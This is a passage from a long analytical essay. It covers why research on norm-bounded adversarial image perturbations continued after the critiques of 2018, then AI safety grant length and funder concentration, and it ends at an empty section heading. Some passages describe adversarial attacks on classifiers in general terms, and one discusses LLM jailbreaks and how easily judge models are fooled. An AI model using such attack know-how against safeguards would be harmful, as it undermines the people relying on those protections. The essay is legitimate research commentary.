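The ℓp ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. A norm-bounded adversarial example is an image in this ball that the model gets wrong.

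The choice of p determines which changes count as small. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As p increases, the largest change matters more, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. A common limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, this lets an attacker raise or lower every number in the image by up to 8, about 3% of the range. In a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once but may not turn a single black pixel white.

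The defender moves first by training a classifier, a model that gives each image a label such as "cat". The attacker then receives a random test image x with the correct label y, and usually knows everything about the model. The attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker wins if the model mislabels the altered image. The defender's score, called robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly.

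Attackers can rarely find the best δ exactly. They usually calculate the gradient, which shows how L would respond to a slight change in each number, and take many small steps in the direction that increases L. If this search works badly, the defence scores better than it should.

### Gilmer and colleagues' argument

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined papers that proposed defences against small image perturbations as security work. Well over fifty recent papers had used much the same rules.

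Their argument starts from the premise that a defence makes a system more secure only if it stops something attackers could and would want to do. Researchers therefore have to describe the attackers they have in mind and what limits them.

The next premise is that real attackers are seldom limited to tiny changes. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match may want to get past a system that recognises copyrighted video. The fight must still be enjoyable to watch, but viewers won't mind a cropped picture or a large border, and pirates already make such obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. Many papers had mentioned subtly altered stop signs that might fool a self-driving car, but a vandal could more easily knock the sign over.

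Even attackers who needed to escape notice would have little reason to stay within an ℓp limit. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, yet for most images it is a large change in every ℓp norm. Changes within the usual limit can also be visible. In the experiments for *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), people marked 39% of image pairs as different when the ℓ∞ limit was 8/255, and 11% when it was 4/255.

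The argument also depends on the premise that a defence that works against small changes may fail against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the best defence at the time for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the ℓ∞ limits it was designed for. When they altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, the model's accuracy fell to zero.

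Finally, defences have a price. Many of them made the model worse at labelling ordinary images, and an attacker who is free to submit any image needs only one that the model already gets wrong. If a defence loses C points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains G points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of inputs that are attacks exceeds

C / (C + G).

A loss of 5 points and a gain of 45 would give a threshold of 10%. Gilmer and colleagues report a threshold of 7.1% for one published defence, and the attacks would also have to be of the kind that defence was built for.

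"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" concluded that success at defending against small image perturbations under the standard rules has no clear relationship to security. It did not call for all such research to stop. Researchers could either study more realistic attackers or give a different reason for studying small perturbations, such as to understand why neural networks make these mistakes.

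Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, had helped devise the norm-bounded problem. According to the paper, he and two colleagues meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score and hoped its solution would apply more widely, but so far it hadn't. In his slides for *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow describes the norm ball as useful for basic research but "not the real game". He didn't accept every step of the critique, however. A footnote records the view that studying small changes can be valuable basic research and may later help with security. In another passage, Goodfellow objects to judging a defence mainly by its errors on ordinary test images, because attackers care about whether errors are easy to find and repeat.

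### Defences that failed under their own rules

Critics of this research also had evidence that many of its defences did not work, which is a separate question from whether the research was relevant. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers had argued that all nine worked against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless to standard attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker set out in each paper.

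The other two defences used versions of adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. A model trained with the stronger version was 47% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. An undefended model was 95% accurate on the same dataset without any attack, so even the stronger defence was far from solving the problem.

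Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 newer defences from leading conferences, again under the rules each paper had set, and reduced the accuracy of all 13 to far below the reported figures. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but all 13 had passed peer review.

Gilmer and colleagues' argument would have been just as strong if all 22 defences had worked perfectly, because the streaming pirate could still have cropped the picture. The defences' failures show that norm-bounded robustness is hard to achieve, not that it isn't worth having. In a ranking of agendas, the challenge to relevance lowers the value of success, while the broken defences lower its probability. If each halved the factor it affects, the expected value of the work would fall to a quarter.

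Researchers responded much more readily to the criticism of their methods, which did not require them to change topic. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defence papers that included tests against attacks designed specifically for the proposed defence rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The tests were often too weak.

The failure of proposed defences may even have helped to keep the research going. Each broken defence left the problem open for another paper, and papers that broke defences could be published too.

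### How much work continued

Nicholas Carlini, who took part in both re-evaluations, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. The list held 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has continued the list automatically and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, or about 240 a month. The group trained a classifier on Carlini's entries and includes any new paper that scores at least 40%, so some additions may not be about adversarial examples.

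Both totals include many papers unrelated to norm-bounded changes to images. The 40 papers from August 2026 that scored 90% or more give a rough idea of how many. Judging by their titles, 12 concern other kinds of data or attack, such as malware, financial records or poisoned training data. Another five are about physical objects, visible patches or attacks described as "unrestricted". At most 23 could therefore be about norm-bounded changes to images, and few can be confirmed from their titles. Papers with lower scores are often about tricking language models, so the share among all 226 papers from August is probably smaller. Neither 2,806 nor any figure close to it is a sound estimate of the number of new papers on small image perturbations.

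Individual papers are better evidence that the agenda has survived. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) appeared in February. In July, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, proposed a better way to rank defences. The usual benchmark, RobustBench, scores each model at a single limit ε, and they found that the ranking depends heavily on the limit chosen. When they varied the limit in the ℓ2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Their alternative makes the score more reliable by covering a range of limits and four norms, but it still scores defences in the standard game, so it is still open to the objection from 2018.

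In October, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) examined what happens when an attacker with a fixed ℓ1 budget may not concentrate much of it on any one input value. Across 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack, attackers typically kept 97% of their success. Shirian and colleagues mention that others have questioned the use of ℓp norms as a model of security, and justify the convention by saying that it allows reproducible comparisons. They evidently knew of the objection and didn't see it as a reason to choose another problem, so the reallocation lag here can't be explained by researchers being unaware of the challenge.

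### Why norm-bounded work is easy to publish

A norm bound gives researchers a precise problem. Human perception is hard to measure, and *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) approximates it with the ℓp norm. The paper excludes other attackers because "even in such a simple setting, progress has been limited". This is a reasonable way to choose a scientific problem, but researchers who follow it will stay in the simple setting until someone solves it.

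Attacks that make only small changes to an image are also easy to score. A sufficiently small change doesn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so the original label still applies and a computer can score thousands of attacks without human help. If attackers may submit any image, a person has to look at it and decide what it shows.

Two months after Gilmer and colleagues' critique, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) tried to make this harder game practical. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, they proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles and could decline to answer when unsure. An attack would count only if the model was confidently wrong about an image and every human judge agreed on what it showed. Because people had to check the images, each team could submit at most ten attacks a day. A defence had to survive for 90 days to win the main prize.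 The organisers needed judges, a review board and prize money, while someone testing a norm-bounded defence could download the data and start the same afternoon. The October 2026 paper has three authors, two of whom describe themselves as independent researchers. Low barriers to entry are good for science in general, but they also make it easy for people to keep adding to an agenda of doubtful value.

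Scores in the standard game are also easy to compare. If a new defence raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points at the usual limit, reviewers can see at once what it has achieved. Comparing a better spam filter with a better face-recognition system is much harder because their attackers have different goals and limits.

Reviewers added to the problem in other ways. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) estimated that each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, and that too few people were qualified to check them. Some flawed defences got through by luck. Researchers who had spent six months on a defence had little reason to try hard to break it, because breaking it would have left them with a negative result that nobody would publish. Carlini also knew of good papers that never got into conferences because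 they defended against a narrower, more realistic attacker, while reviewers expected a defence to work in every setting. Following Gilmer and colleagues' advice could therefore make research harder to publish.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued that after so many defences had failed, reviewers were demanding near-perfect ones while accepting attacks that relied on implausible access to a system. In one published attack, a doctor or nurse has full knowledge of the model that a hospital uses to detect snooping in patient records. Eykholt and colleagues thought this discouraged practical security measures, such as detecting when someone sends a model thousands of strange queries. All 31 defences against such attacks in a widely available IBM toolkit either modified the model or filtered its inputs.

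Reviewers may have been too lenient with defences in 2020 and too strict in 2024, or inconsistent throughout. Either way, a researcher who wanted to protect a real system under realistic assumptions would have struggled to get the work accepted.

Doctoral projects explain part of the delay. A student who began a five-year doctorate on norm-bounded defences in September 2017 could already have had working code, a supervisor who knew the subject and perhaps half a paper when the critique appeared ten months later. Finishing the thesis in 2022 would have been sensible, and the student might have published from it for another year.

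That accounts for papers up to about 2023. A student finishing a five-year doctorate on the topic in 2026 began in 2021, three years after the critique, and had no past work to protect. By the earlier test of what a newcomer would do, neither switching costs nor the sunk-cost effect can be the main reason the student chose the topic. More likely, a supervisor knew the topic well, the datasets were free, and a clear result had a good chance of acceptance. Some of these students go on to review papers and supervise students of their own, which maintains the supply of people trained to work on the problem.

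### The case for continuing

Supporters of norm-bounded (ℓp) research have a serious argument for it apart from career incentives. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues conceded that the ℓp setting is highly limited and doesn't match real threats very well. They still considered it useful because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

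If a real attacker can make every change in the norm ball and others besides, robustness inside the ball is necessary for security against that attacker, though not sufficient. The argument is weaker for attackers who can't control individual pixels, such as someone holding a printed sign in front of a camera, because they may be unable to make the precise changes that the norm ball allows.

A necessary condition is also not always the best thing to work on first. If pirates can evade a copyright filter by cropping the video, protecting the filter against tiny changes won't hinder them until it can also catch cropped videos. That protection could still prove essential, but a company that can fund only one project would do better to start with the attack people are using.

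Carlini and colleagues gave two other reasons for the research that don't involve malicious attackers. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it quickly. The other is to understand how machines differ from people. A model can beat humans at labelling ordinary images and then drop to random guessing after changes that wouldn't fool a person. Gilmer and colleagues had exempted work with aims like these from their critique.

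Robustness to small ℓp changes also remains an open problem after a decade of research, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). They argued that if researchers can't make a model reliable when they know exactly what an attacker may do, there is little hope of doing so when the attacker may do anything.

It is less clear whether a solution would improve security, even with the strongest kind of defence, known as a certified defence. Researchers prove that no change within a given distance of an image will alter the model's answer, so no later attack can break that guarantee. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the proof doesn't show the answer is correct. A classifier that gave every image the same label could be certified on all of them. An image that an attacker has already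 altered can also be certified, and most certificates don't cover rotations. Cullen and colleagues wanted certification research to focus more on actual applications. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar recommendation seven years earlier.

Experience up to 2025 also gave some support to Gilmer and colleagues' view of how attackers behave. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals had used gradient-based adversarial examples to cause harm in a working system. People trying to fool vision systems generally used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask. The record is incomplete because victims and attackers don't publish everything, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda noted that the risk could grow as vision models gain more control over physical systems.

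### What happened when the problems became more realistic

Many researchers have since moved to attacks on language models, where the attackers are more realistic. Anyone can type a jailbreak, and the text doesn't have to stay within a set distance of an original input. In 2025, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argued that this shift had made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

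An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but a jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but the judge can make mistakes, and an attack may fool it along with the target. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score very well simply because the two models agree. It is also difficult to search for attacks in text, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as brightness can, and human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Companies could change their products without notice, so other researchers couldn't repeat tests on them.

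Rando and colleagues also described the opposing view that progress looks slower only because researchers now work on real security problems. They accepted that demonstrating an attack on a real product can be worthwhile even when no one can measure the harm exactly. But for research meant to advance understanding, they recommended formal sub-problems like those that ℓp bounds had provided for images. Otherwise, they warned, another decade of work might produce little meaningful progress.

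This is a good reason not to treat the years spent on norm-bounded perturbations as entirely wasted. Researchers who study jailbreaks have a more relevant problem but find it harder to tell whether they are making progress. A formal sub-problem could help them measure it, but the work on images shows that such a problem can attract papers long after people have begun to doubt that its solution will carry over. Anyone who proposes one for language models could say from the start what evidence would show that progress on it helps with the real problem.

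### Whether the critique was ever decisive

Whether the critique was decisive depends on the decision-maker's goal. For someone trying in 2018 to protect systems already in use, it probably was. It identified better problems, including spam, malware and copyright evasion, where researchers could study existing attackers. Checking its main premises did not require a long experiment.

The critique was not decisive for someone trying to understand why neural networks fail, and it was not presented as decisive for them. The hardest case to judge is a funder who hoped that defences against small changes would lead to generally reliable models. The MNIST test counted against that hope, but it was a single test on a simple dataset. Well-informed people disagreed. Carlini had commented on a draft of the critique and had broken more of these defences than almost anyone, and he wrote in 2020, "I believe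 in this research direction".

The reallocation lag for security work began in July 2018 and had lasted more than eight years by October 2026, but for basic research it may never have begun. Counting papers can't distinguish the two kinds of research, because a paper may look much the same whichever purpose it was written for.

The reasons researchers give are more revealing. Gilmer and colleagues had suggested an alternative to changing topic: researchers could stop presenting the work as security. This would have required no new skills, data or equipment. Yet *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) calls the threat of adversarial examples "especially alarming" for autonomous vehicles, and two paragraphs later adopts norm-bounded attacks because they are "well-defined to evaluate". One paper can't show how common this was. But where researchers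 kept both the old method and the old justification five years after the critique, the need to retrain can't explain why they kept the justification.

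## How grant length and a small number of funders affect redirection

Researchers who accept a decisive finding and are willing to retrain may still be funded by a grant for the old agenda. The grant term that ties a group to its topic is usually not the grant's length.

### What the terms of a grant tie down

A grant's length determines how long a group can pay its staff, and its restrictions determine what they may work on. Two laboratories might each have three years of funding, one for "AI safety research" and the other for training SAEs on a particular model. Both can keep their staff for that time, but the second has to keep them working on SAEs.

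Renewal terms can tie a group to an agenda even if the grant has no restrictions. Suppose a group with a three-year grant must apply for the next one in month 30. If a new agenda takes 6 months to learn and another 12 to produce a convincing result, the group can't safely switch after month 12. With a five-year grant and an application due in month 54, it could switch as late as month 36. A longer grant therefore gives researchers more time to change their topic, if they are free to choose it.

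A group that depends on one funder is tied to that funder's opinions. If 90% of a laboratory's income comes from one foundation, its director will find it hard to leave an agenda the foundation likes, or to stay with one the foundation no longer likes. A laboratory with five equal funders could lose any one of them and keep 80% of its income.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, describe a case in which renewal mattered more than restrictions. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and strongly advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi took the grant and put almost all of his effort into the third project anyway, expecting to lose the funding if he didn't get good data in time. He got the data, the NIH renewed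 the grant in 1984, and the work later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. The example is subject to survivorship bias, because papers about creativity are less likely to include scientists who took the same risk and lost their laboratories.

### How quickly money comes free

Suppose a funder makes grants that last L years, spreads their start dates evenly and cannot recall any money. On any given day, its grants have between 0 and L years left to run, in equal proportions. The share of the money that comes free within t years is therefore

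t / L,

for any t up to L. With three-year grants, the funder can redirect a third of its money within a year and all of it within three. The average wait is 18 months.

If a fraction f of the money comes with permission to change topic, that part can move at once, and the share available within t years rises to

f + (1 − f) × t / L.

The table shows how much of the money could go to a new agenda within one year.

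| Grant length | No permission | Permission for half the money | Permission for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 years | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| 5 years | 20% | 60% | 84% |

If money already granted can't be redirected before a grant ends, a funder with two-year grants can redirect 30 percentage points more of its funding in the first year than a funder with five-year grants. If 80% of that money can be redirected early, the gap is 6 points.

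Permission to change direction helps only if the researchers want to change. If the funder accepts a decisive finding and the researchers don't, the funder still has to wait for the grant to end. A funder that expects to overrule its grantees should therefore prefer short grants, while one that trusts them to notice when they are wrong can make long, flexible ones.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024, so the start dates of its grants aren't evenly spread. If all its grants from 2024 to 2026 ran for three years, only the 2024 grants, which make up 11% of the total, would end in 2027. But if it committed another $1 billion in 2027, it could give all of that to a new agenda. It would mostly have to find new people to spend the money, because existing groups would still be working under their old grants.

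In some cases, funders can also withdraw money they have promised but not yet paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to Manifund, SFF withdrew a recommended grant in October 2026, three days after announcing it, because it objected to the researcher's public statements. SFF had already paid the researcher an earlier grant.

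### The length and flexibility of current grants

Few AI safety grants seem to commit money for many years. The table gives recent examples from Manifund, Coefficient Giving and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*. The FAR.AI figure comes from Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies Coefficient Giving's grant records.

| Grant or call for proposals | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact seed grants for new projects | $20,000–$200,000 | 6–12 months |
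| AI Forge, for university-led teams | about $1.5 million | 1 year |
| Multi-agent safety call by Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others | up to $1 million | 1–2 years |
| Coefficient Giving's AI governance call | $200,000–$2 million a year | 1–2 years |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | more than $70 million | 2 years |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to FAR.AI | $28.7 million | 3 years |
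| Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million | 3 years |

The open calls offer grants of at most two years, so in the staggered model at least half of their money would become available within a year. The three-year grants went to established organisations and also tend to be more flexible. The FAR.AI grant pays for the expansion of a technical research team rather than for one method. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, has a three-year grant of $25.6 million for general support, so it can decide how to spend the money. The governance call also allows general support.

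University researchers usually have less freedom, because they win money with a proposal for particular work. AI Forge grants last only a year, though, so a team that regrets its proposal won't be tied to it for long. Having to look for more money almost at once may be a more serious problem, because the team's most convincing evidence will be results from the agenda it already knows.

### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

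Azoulay and colleagues found that scientists with longer funding changed topic more, which suggests that long grants do not cause lock-in by themselves. They compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended largely on shorter NIH grants.

The Hughes investigators were already somewhat more successful before their appointment, so a simple comparison would have overstated the programme's effect. Azoulay and colleagues removed people who had no reasonable match in the other group, which left 69 Hughes investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Hughes investigators and compared how each group's output changed.

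By this estimate, scientists appointed as Hughes investigators published 39% more papers, and 97% more papers in the top 1% by citations, than they would have otherwise. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that ranked below the worst of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

They also changed topic more. Of the subject keywords on their later papers, 8.5% had already appeared on their papers from before the appointment, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. The gap is modest but remained after adjustment for the scientists' earlier records.

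The two kinds of funding differed in much more than length. The NIH paid for a particular project, whereas the institute chose "people, not projects" and let them drop an approach that wasn't working. The institute also gave them detailed feedback from eminent scientists. If it ended an appointment, it kept funding the scientist for two more years while they looked for other money. Hughes investigators also had bigger budgets, and per dollar they published no more than the NIH grantees did.

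The official lengths of NIH grants and Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointments overlapped. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years, while the first Hughes appointment lasted three years for about 15% of the sample, five for 70% and seven for 15%. Renewal made the actual difference larger, because the institute ended only 15.5% of appointments at the first review. A scientist's recent output did not predict who would lose their appointment at that stage. At the second review, the institute ended 28% of the remaining appointments, and output did matter. Most people with a five-year appointment could therefore expect about ten years of support.

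Some of the eight investigators Azoulay and colleagues interviewed waited until their first renewal to try anything new. The group's output began to pull ahead only four or five years after appointment. That is a long time in AI safety, where a new agenda may have to prove useful within a couple of years.

The institute may also have been good at choosing scientists who were about to change direction anyway. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule this out, although they point out that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't simply apply. Their results are good evidence that scientists can change topic under long funding, but not that the length of the funding was responsible. The study also didn't test the effect of long grants that restrict researchers to one project.

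### Testing length on its own

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities to imagine an unexpected grant that they could spend on any project. They separated the effect of the grant's length from that of its other terms by randomly varying the length from 2 to 10 years and the size from $100,000 to $2 million. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make from a list of five, which included pursuing riskier projects and projects less related to their current work.

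About a third of the professors chose less related projects, and grant length made no detectable difference to that share. Doubling the length raised it by roughly half a percentage point, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 2.6. Larger grants tended to lead professors to expand existing projects, and may have slightly discouraged new directions.

Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on untenured professors. Myers and Tham suggest that people without secure jobs may face evaluations that come too soon for a longer grant to matter. Most researchers at AI safety nonprofits don't have tenure either, so a five-year grant may not make them much bolder unless they also have some assurance about what happens afterwards.

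Only 3.3% of the people Myers and Tham invited completed the survey, and what professors say they would do with imaginary money may differ from what they do with real grants. But the result fits the staggered model, in which length matters little once most of the money is flexible. It also suggests that funders can't expect longer grants to lead many researchers to change topics. When a group stays with an agenda it would like to leave, the grant's restrictions and the prospect of renewal are more likely causes than its end date.

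### Who pays for AI safety research

Manifund compiled the most recent figures in November 2026. They cover AI safety grants in general, including policy and training as well as research, and many of the 2026 figures are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
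| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. Its own 2025 total of $351 million is lower because it counts a narrower set of grants, but would still give it 69%. The apparent fall in 2026 is less certain because it depends partly on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November, and without its row, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 62%. Macroscopic's $100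 million is also an upper limit that covers other causes.

There are fewer independent donors than rows in the table. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn is funding the rest. Both also support Lightcone Commons. Some money may also appear in two rows, because funders give to each other. But Coefficient Giving has been finding other donors, and according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million from them across all causes, more than twice the previous year's figure.

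Governments and companies also provide money that the table leaves out, such as the funding for AI Forge and the Alignment Project. Public funders can redirect their money too, as the British research agency ARIA did when it reassigned £18 million of AI safety funding. Companies mostly pay for safety research by employing their own staff, and their support for outside research varies a good deal. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, appears to be winding down a $10 million fund set up in 2023.

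New donors have been slow to arrive. In July 2026, Manifund observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. In September, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, or at most about 1% of the 2026 total each year.

### What happens when one funder dominates

Funder concentration, a field's dependence on a few sources of money, can make redirection either very slow or very fast. Suppose every funder takes between 0 and 24 months to accept a decisive finding, with each delay equally likely. The average delay is 12 months whether the field has one funder or ten. But there is a 25% chance that a single funder moves no money for 18 months, while the chance that ten independent funders all take that long is about one in a million. The first of the ten will typically move after 2 months and the last after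 22, whereas a single funder can move everything as soon as it accepts the finding.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving concedes that it was slow to accept that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and that it was "playing catch-up". It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making its own grants for such work in the meantime. Once Coefficient Giving changed its mind, it moved quickly. It says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. This speed helps the field only if the few people making the decisions choose well.

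A small independent funder can support an idea before the large one is ready. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that began with $143,000 from four individual grantmakers in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund was raising money for more such grants, so it chose a successful example. Still, Coefficient Giving could back the group in 2026 only because someone had kept it going until then.

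The ten funders in the example help because they decide independently, but real funders often don't. For instance, the head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. Several funders rely on the same few experts, so they may well make the same mistake.

Grantees can protect themselves by limiting how much they take from one source. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single funder such as Good Ventures, so that $1 from someone else may allow them to accept another $1 from Good Ventures. Under the same limit, a group that loses $1 from a smaller donor may have to turn down $1 from the larger one.

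A laboratory with several funders may still depend on one of them for most of its money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the laboratory's supporters. If the total includes all of Coefficient Giving's three-year, $28.7 million grant, that grant could account for up to 96% of the money.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

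In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that together received less than 5% of its annual grants. It had already told the affected grantees. A commenter on *Linkpost An update from Good Ventures* listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (research on whether AI systems could have moral status) as areas being dropped.

Good Ventures said it withdrew from these areas because it had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. Moskovitz added in the discussion that each extra area took time and energy, including those where he lacked conviction, and that relying on Good Ventures as the sole funder also created problems. Because new evidence about these areas was not the stated reason, the case can't show whether a dominant funder responds well to a decisive finding,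 but it does show how quickly one can withdraw and what happens to its grantees.

The decision applied immediately to new grants, but money already committed was still paid out. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which got 80–90% of its funding from this funder, wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that its existing grant would last until the end of 2025, about 18 months after the announcement. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, then agreed to cover the gap until the end of 2026.

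Others found only partial funding. The same foundation agreed to support the insect work of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, but Rethink Priorities had no secure funding for its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals. It had raised some money for research on digital minds, but no funder had made a long-term commitment. A new foundation for scientists who study insect welfare had not yet replaced all the funding they had lost. These accounts come from organisations that chose to reply, so they can't show how many closed without saying anything.

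The withdrawal also affected groups outside the listed areas. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, lost its support from Good Ventures. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone as saying that, as far as it knew, most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still considered LessWrong well worth funding. If that is right, the funding ended even though the people paid to compare these opportunities had not changed their ranking. By late 2024, Lightcone was asking the public for about $3 million to cover the next 12 months, in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

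Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, blamed Open Philanthropy for some of this dependence. In the discussion of the announcement, he said its staff had discouraged Lightcone from building grantmaking systems that might have attracted other donors. Another commenter replied that Tallinn was already paying for that work, so it was reasonable for Open Philanthropy to leave it to him. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged diversification. He also accepted that his decisions were having a chilling effect he hadn't intended.

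In their replies, grantees mostly described looking for new donors rather than changing topic. The Shrimp Welfare Project, for example, was still working on shrimp after Good Ventures moved its money. A funder that wants researchers to take up a better agenda may have to fund the change, not just stop paying for the old agenda. Open Philanthropy had earlier done something similar on a small scale. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records a $370,000 "exit grant" for the parts of Lightcone's work it no longer wanted to support.

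Exit grants delay the release of money. If every group in the staggered model received an extra year of funding after its grant ended, no money would become available in the first year. But the delay is much less costly if the group is allowed to spend that year learning the new agenda. For a group that costs $1 million a year and needs 6 months to retrain, the transition would cost the funder about $500,000, and the group would still have half a year to show what it could do.

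## Whether public promises and compute budgets bind AI companies

AI companies fund their own safety research, so they rarely have to wait for a grant to end before they redirect it. They may still be slow to do so, because a company that has announced a research effort, hired for it and set aside chips for it has reasons to continue even if the research goes badly.

### What a company can promise

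A company can promise to work on a problem, use a particular method, finish by a certain date, or spend a certain amount of resources. One announcement may contain all of these promises, but each constrains the company differently.

A promise to work on a problem attracts recruits who care about it and may leave if the company loses interest. That gives managers a reason to continue the work, though it hardly limits how the researchers approach the problem. A promise to use a particular method is more restrictive, because the company will hire specialists who would lose a lot by switching to another. By dropping the method, the company would also show investors and the press that it had backed the wrong idea.

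A deadline gives outsiders a date on which to ask what happened. It can make researchers work faster, but it also makes a late change of method less attractive. Under the earlier rule for when to switch methods, a team that would lose 6 months by switching and has 24 months left should switch only if the old method is worth less than three-quarters as much as the new one. With 9 months left, it should switch only if the old method is worth less than a third as much. A team could therefore reach its deadline using a method it would not choose if it were starting again.

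A promise of computing power is most binding when the chips are already reserved. A team with a reservation until December can keep using the chips after executives lose interest in September, and may run large experiments partly to avoid losing its allocation. Without a reservation, the team depends on the company's fear of embarrassment, which is weak if outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its promise.

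### The Superalignment announcement

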